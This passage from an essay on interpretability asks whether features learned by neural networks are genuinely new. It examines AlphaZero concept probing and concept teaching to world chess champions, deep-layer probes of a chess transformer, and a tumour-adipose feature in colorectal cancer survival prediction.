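Researchers can intervene on the data or on the subject itself, and each kind of intervention tests something different. *RoentMod* (2026) edits chest X-rays to test which cues a network uses. If adding a clinic's marker or a subtle change in the lung alters the diagnosis, the network is using that cue, but the edit can't show whether the lung change has anything to do with disease.

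Intervening on the subject can help distinguish new knowledge from artefacts of the data. Buckner notes that treating the migraine aura wouldn't change the forest. By contrast, if biologists alter a protein at the positions a learned feature responds to and its folding changes as the feature predicts, the feature is very unlikely to be an artefact. They still have to make sure the alteration didn't affect the folding in some other way.

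A real sign can fail this test, because it doesn't have to cause the outcome. Lowering a fever doesn't cure the infection, but fever is still a real sign of it. The slurred R wave could be a sign of heart damage without causing death.

### Confirming a mechanism

The most demanding test is to propose a mechanism and confirm it by experiment. A plausible explanation isn't enough, because people can find one for almost any result. Beer raises the risk of gout, and gout can affect the knee, so someone could have explained the beer result this way without considering that it came from differences between X-ray machines.

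The mechanism therefore has to predict something that wasn't in the network's data. For example, if damaged heart muscle causes the slurred R wave, scans should find more damage in patients who have the slurring than in similar patients who don't. For fragment length in Alzheimer's disease, researchers could also test the rival explanation by splitting each person's blood sample, processing the halves after different delays, and comparing the fragment lengths. If ordinary delays produce a difference as large as the one between patients and healthy people, the claim is doubtful.

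A confirmed mechanism may explain only part of a network's performance. A feature can also be real, rather than an artefact of the data, even if its mechanism is unknown, as is probably the case for red cell distribution width.

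## Teaching a network's features to people

A feature can pass every test for artefacts and still be something that experts already use. Chess is a good place to study whether a feature is new to people, because no scanner or hospital can add artefacts to the data. The position and the rules determine which moves are best, so anything new that a chess network finds must be a combination or use of this information that players have missed.

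### Human concepts in a self-taught program

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates the result of the game. The search applies the network to many possible continuations before the program moves.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether AlphaZero's network had learned human concepts, although it had never seen a human game. They had a convenient list of domain features in the code of conventional chess programs. Stockfish 8, for example, scores a position using terms for material (the value of each side's pieces), king safety and mobility. The team used these terms and programmed 116 further concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

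The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of training. Many concepts were hard to read from the raw input or the untrained network, but became much easier to read after about 32,000 of the million training steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, probes could predict Stockfish's total score with an R² above 0.75 after ten layers. These results are strong evidence that the network rediscovered known concepts, although some, especially ones about pawns, remained hard to read.

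In 12 of its largest errors, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's scoring code doesn't need to account for such captures because its search follows them to the end. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network has to account for some of them. The errors therefore probably reflect how the two programs divide the work between search and evaluation, rather than a difference in how they judge chess positions.

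### How much of the evaluation do these concepts explain?

McGrath and colleagues also fitted a student model that predicts AlphaZero's evaluation from human concepts:

predicted evaluation = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + b)

The c's are the concepts, and tanh keeps the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). When the student had only the differences in piece counts, its weights settled near the values beginners learn, with a queen worth many pawns. When it had six broader Stockfish concepts, material and space mattered first, and king safety, threats and mobility became important later in training.

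However, the main text gives only these weights, not the share of AlphaZero's evaluation that the concepts explain. The R² of 0.75 is not that share, because it measures how well AlphaZero's layers predict Stockfish's score. A layer could contain all the information needed to predict Stockfish's score even if the network based much of its own evaluation on something else. For the Mayo age network, the corresponding share was 70 per cent.

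The later layers may contain unknown concepts. Most human concepts became readable in the first ten layers, and readability then levelled off or fell. When the team split the later layers' activations into simpler components, most remained unexplained. These could be new concepts, known concepts missing from the list, or steps in choosing a move.

### Finding a concept in a line of play

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract new concepts and teach them to world champions. They started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. These disagreements reflect something AlphaZero learned late in training. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, so it would be expected to score about 61 per cent against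 the other.

For each position, AlphaZero's search produces the line of play it prefers and others that it rates lower. The method looks for a direction v in a layer along which the preferred line always scores at least as high:

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the layer's activations after move t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line. Among the directions that satisfy the inequality, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. A working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides of the inequality, because otherwise the method would pick a direction made entirely of zeros. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the method reverses the inequality.

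Suppose a layer has three numbers and the minimum gap is 1:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| After move 2 | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |

The first number is higher in the preferred line both times, while the other two are each higher once and lower once. The method therefore returns the direction (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 after both moves.

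The next step is to find prototypes, which are other positions where the same direction separates the preferred line from a rejected one at every move. Some positions will match by luck, so candidates need further tests. If a pair of lines gave ten independent comparisons, a meaningless direction would pass all ten in about one position in 1,000, and a search of 100,000 positions would find about 100 false prototypes.

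### What a weaker AlphaZero can learn

The first filter is teachability, here meaning that another program can learn the concept from examples. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. For each concept, Schut and colleagues chose the latest version that agreed with the final AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained this student to imitate the final AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest.

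One student trained on prototypes of a concept, and another trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The second student was a control, since almost any lesson from a stronger player might help. The student that studied prototypes learned faster. After 50 passes through a small set of them, it did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of playing itself.

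This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The paper links that figure to the 20 per cent rule for choosing a student, so many candidates may have failed because there was no suitable student, rather than because a student tried and failed to learn them.

Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The prototypes therefore seem unusually instructive in general, and some of what a student learns from them is probably not specific to the concept.

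### The novelty score

To choose which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They then computed the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions it spans:

| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
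| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than the human games, so at least that many of their directions are absent from the human sample. The human games may also have directions that AlphaZero's lack. Schut and colleagues argue that more varied positions can't explain the gap, because the ranks at the input are almost equal. This argument is weak because input rank reflects only weighted sums of simple facts, such as which piece is on which square. Two sets of games can have the same input rank and still combine the pieces very differently.

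The second filter scores each concept direction v separately:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The h's are k basis directions from the human games, and the a's are k from AlphaZero's games. Each minimum is the smallest error possible when rebuilding v as a weighted sum of one set, with the β's and γ's as the weights. For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and k be 1. If the human direction is (1, 0), the error is 0.64. If AlphaZero's is (0, 1), the error is 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

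AlphaZero's own network encoded both sets of games, so the score compares the positions that people and AlphaZero reach rather than how they think about them. The score could class an idea as new even though grandmasters understand it perfectly, if they rarely get to use it because their opponents avoid it. It could also class an idea as old when no player has ever grasped it, if the relevant positions often arise in human games.

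The comparison may also favour AlphaZero because the candidate concepts came from its games. A simple check would be to extract directions for well-known concepts from the same games and score them too. If most of those passed, the filter would be detecting where a concept came from rather than whether it is new.

### Four world champions

The final test was with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

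| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the last only slightly. Across the 13 concepts, results rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven times its standard error. That standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, and they rose for eight concepts and fell for two, with a total gain of 11 puzzles. Even the most uniform changes that fit these figures give a standard error of at least about 0.32 across concepts, so the gain would be at most about 2.7 standard errors. That is still decent evidence of improvement, but the calculation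 treats the concepts as independent even though only four people took part.

The preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, 2023) called the result "an important first milestone". The published abstract is more cautious and fairer, calling the human study "preliminary" and the result a proof of concept.

### What did the grandmasters learn?

The paper describes no control group for the human study. Researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last phase, so they couldn't deliberately save easier ones for the end, but with so few puzzles the last set could still have been easier by chance. Practice could also have helped. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might simply expect a quiet regrouping move where a person would normally attack.

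Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They argue that world champions already look for unusual ideas and are therefore harder to influence in this way. But champions may also be especially quick to pick up an opponent's style, so this argument isn't very reassuring. The test with a student program included a comparison with random positions, and the test with people needed a comparison too. For example, two grandmasters could study concept A and two concept B, and all four could then try puzzles on both. If each pair improved mainly on its own concept, general practice would be an unlikely explanation.

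Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of good chess. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' preferences in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two networks gave about 90 per cent probability to one reply for Black, the Berlin defence, while the other two gave 86 and 89 per cent to a different reply. Many players today consider the replies equally good. A grandmaster who learned to share one network's preference may have learned about that network without learning anything about chess. Checking the puzzle solutions with a second AlphaZero or another strong program would help.

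One of the puzzles gives a better idea of what might be new. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens the protection around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved to h6.

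In another puzzle from the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. The grandmaster found the queen move "useful" but called the sacrifice plan "not natural". The grandmaster's score on the concept rose from zero to two out of four.

Players already know about provoking weaknesses and giving up material for long-term gains. Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. That would make them mostly new combinations or new uses, in the terms used earlier, which seems right for these examples. But they also admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. A graph linking the concept to labelled ones connected it to space and to recapturing pieces, but these links are too vague to define it.

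The low starting scores don't prove that the ideas were unknown either. A champion may know an idea but fail to see that it works in a difficult position. Researchers could test for this by including equally difficult puzzles based on familiar ideas. If the champions also solved only a quarter of those, their low scores on AlphaZero's concepts would be little evidence that the concepts were new.

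### When human concepts fade in deeper layers

Some researchers look for unfamiliar features in the parts of a network where human concepts disappear. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed four of its 18 layers for six concepts, including centre control and knight outposts, where pawns protect a knight deep in the opponent's territory.

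Probes detected the concepts in early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. By layer 15, their accuracy was typically 50 to 65 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers develop "alien" representations.

Known concepts can become harder to detect in a network's deeper layers without new ones replacing them. McGrath and colleagues had seen similar drops for threats and material imbalance in AlphaZero, and offered two ordinary explanations. The network may use a concept in a calculation and then discard it, or it may store the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read. The last layers only have to choose a move, so they may not keep the reasoning behind it. Similarly, a player who considers the centre before moving a rook can announce "rook to e1" without mentioning the centre. To find a new concept, researchers have to identify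 what the deeper layers contain.

The probes also had limits. Lomasov and colleagues tried a small neural network that read the activations for the whole position, while the simpler probes read only those for the chosen move. In principle, this larger probe could have reproduced the logistic regression, one of the simpler probes, but its best scores on standard chess were 12 to 17 points lower. The information was available to the larger probe, so it must have failed to learn to extract it, perhaps because it had too few examples. A low score in a deep layer could have the same cause.

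The team also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are useless. Recognition fell by 10 to 20 per cent according to the abstract, but the paper's results show drops of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points when probes trained on standard chess were applied to Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues see this as a sign that the network memorises patterns instead of understanding principles. That is possible, but part of the drop may come from the probes, since they also learned from standard positions.

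### Tumour cells next to fat

In medicine, researchers can check a taught feature against what happens to patients, so they don't have to treat the network's answer as correct. In the best example, *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn and colleagues (2021) studied a network that predicts survival from images of stained tumour tissue. They grouped the tissue patterns into clusters. The cluster with the highest risk score showed tumour cells close to fat, and they called it the tumour adipose feature.

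In Wulczyn and colleagues' analysis, the feature also predicted survival independently of other factors, which suggests it adds information those factors don't provide. They proposed several explanations. Fat beneath the bowel lining might itself be a sign of risk, perhaps because of obesity or inflammatory bowel disease. Fat cells might help the cancer, as researchers have suggested for other tumours. The feature also looks similar to irregular growth at a tumour's edge, which pathologists already knew about. If the feature is only this growth, the network mostly rediscovered a known sign.

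According to *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker in colorectal cancer*, later work confirmed that pathologists can learn to recognise and score the feature, and that it helps predict outcomes. This result is stronger than the one in chess because it shows that the feature is useful when people score it, not just that people can imitate the network.

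The same paper points out that pathologists had independently described a very similar sign, called SARIFA, in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no connective tissue between them. SARIFA is visible on ordinary slides and also predicts worse outcomes. The paper was, as far as its authors knew, the first to link the two findings. The tumour adipose feature was therefore new to most pathologists, but pathologists could have discovered it themselves.

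The independent discovery makes the network's feature more credible, since people and a network using different methods are less likely to make the same mistake. Later evidence also supports the feature. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) examined more than 4,000 patients from four groups and found direct contact between tumour and fat more often in those a network rated high-risk. The network's scores also rose with established warning signs, such as spread to the lymph nodes and poorly differentiated tumour cells, so contact with fat is only part of what such networks detect.

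The network may still have added something to the human version. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA) predicts adverse outcome in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review that pools earlier studies, notes that pathologists have so far recorded only whether the contact is present. Studies of the network's feature found a higher risk when it was widespread than when it was confined to a small area. If the same is true of SARIFA, grading its extent would improve on a yes-or-no score. All the studies in the review were retrospective, so treatment and patient selection could have affected their results.

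### Does being teachable make a feature new?

That people can learn a feature is mainly evidence that it is clear, not that it is new. Novices could learn the chick sexers' bump from an instruction sheet, but professionals already used it. Participants in the mug shot study learned to spot grooming, which everybody already recognised.

A lesson can support a claim of novelty only if the learners are the people most likely to know the feature already. They should do badly on it before the lesson but well on comparable tasks that use familiar ideas, and then improve on this feature in particular. The chess study chose excellent learners, but it lacks the comparisons needed to test the other conditions. For the tumour adipose feature, SARIFA shows that even when a group of experts needs training to recognise a feature, others in their profession may already know it.

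Selecting features that can be taught may work against finding new ones. People learn most easily what they can build from concepts they already have, so a feature that world champions pick up from four examples is probably close to what they already know. By Rule and Piantadosi's measure, they already had most of it. The first filter removed a lot of noise, but it may also have removed the strangest features. Failure to learn a feature isn't evidence that it is new either, because the examples may be poor or there may be nothing to learn.

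Some of AlphaZero's ideas may have become human knowledge before the study began, because chess players have studied its games for years and today's champions prepare with neural networks. Expert opinion can also change quickly without a network. Players long considered the Berlin defence slightly inferior, until the future world champion Vladimir Kramnik adopted it at the highest level.

Games played before AlphaZero would test a concept's novelty more directly than lessons do. Researchers could search them for positions that match the concept's prototypes, then measure how often the strongest players chose the moves it implies. If those players did so about as often as they found the best move in other positions of similar difficulty, they were probably already using the idea, even if no one had named it.
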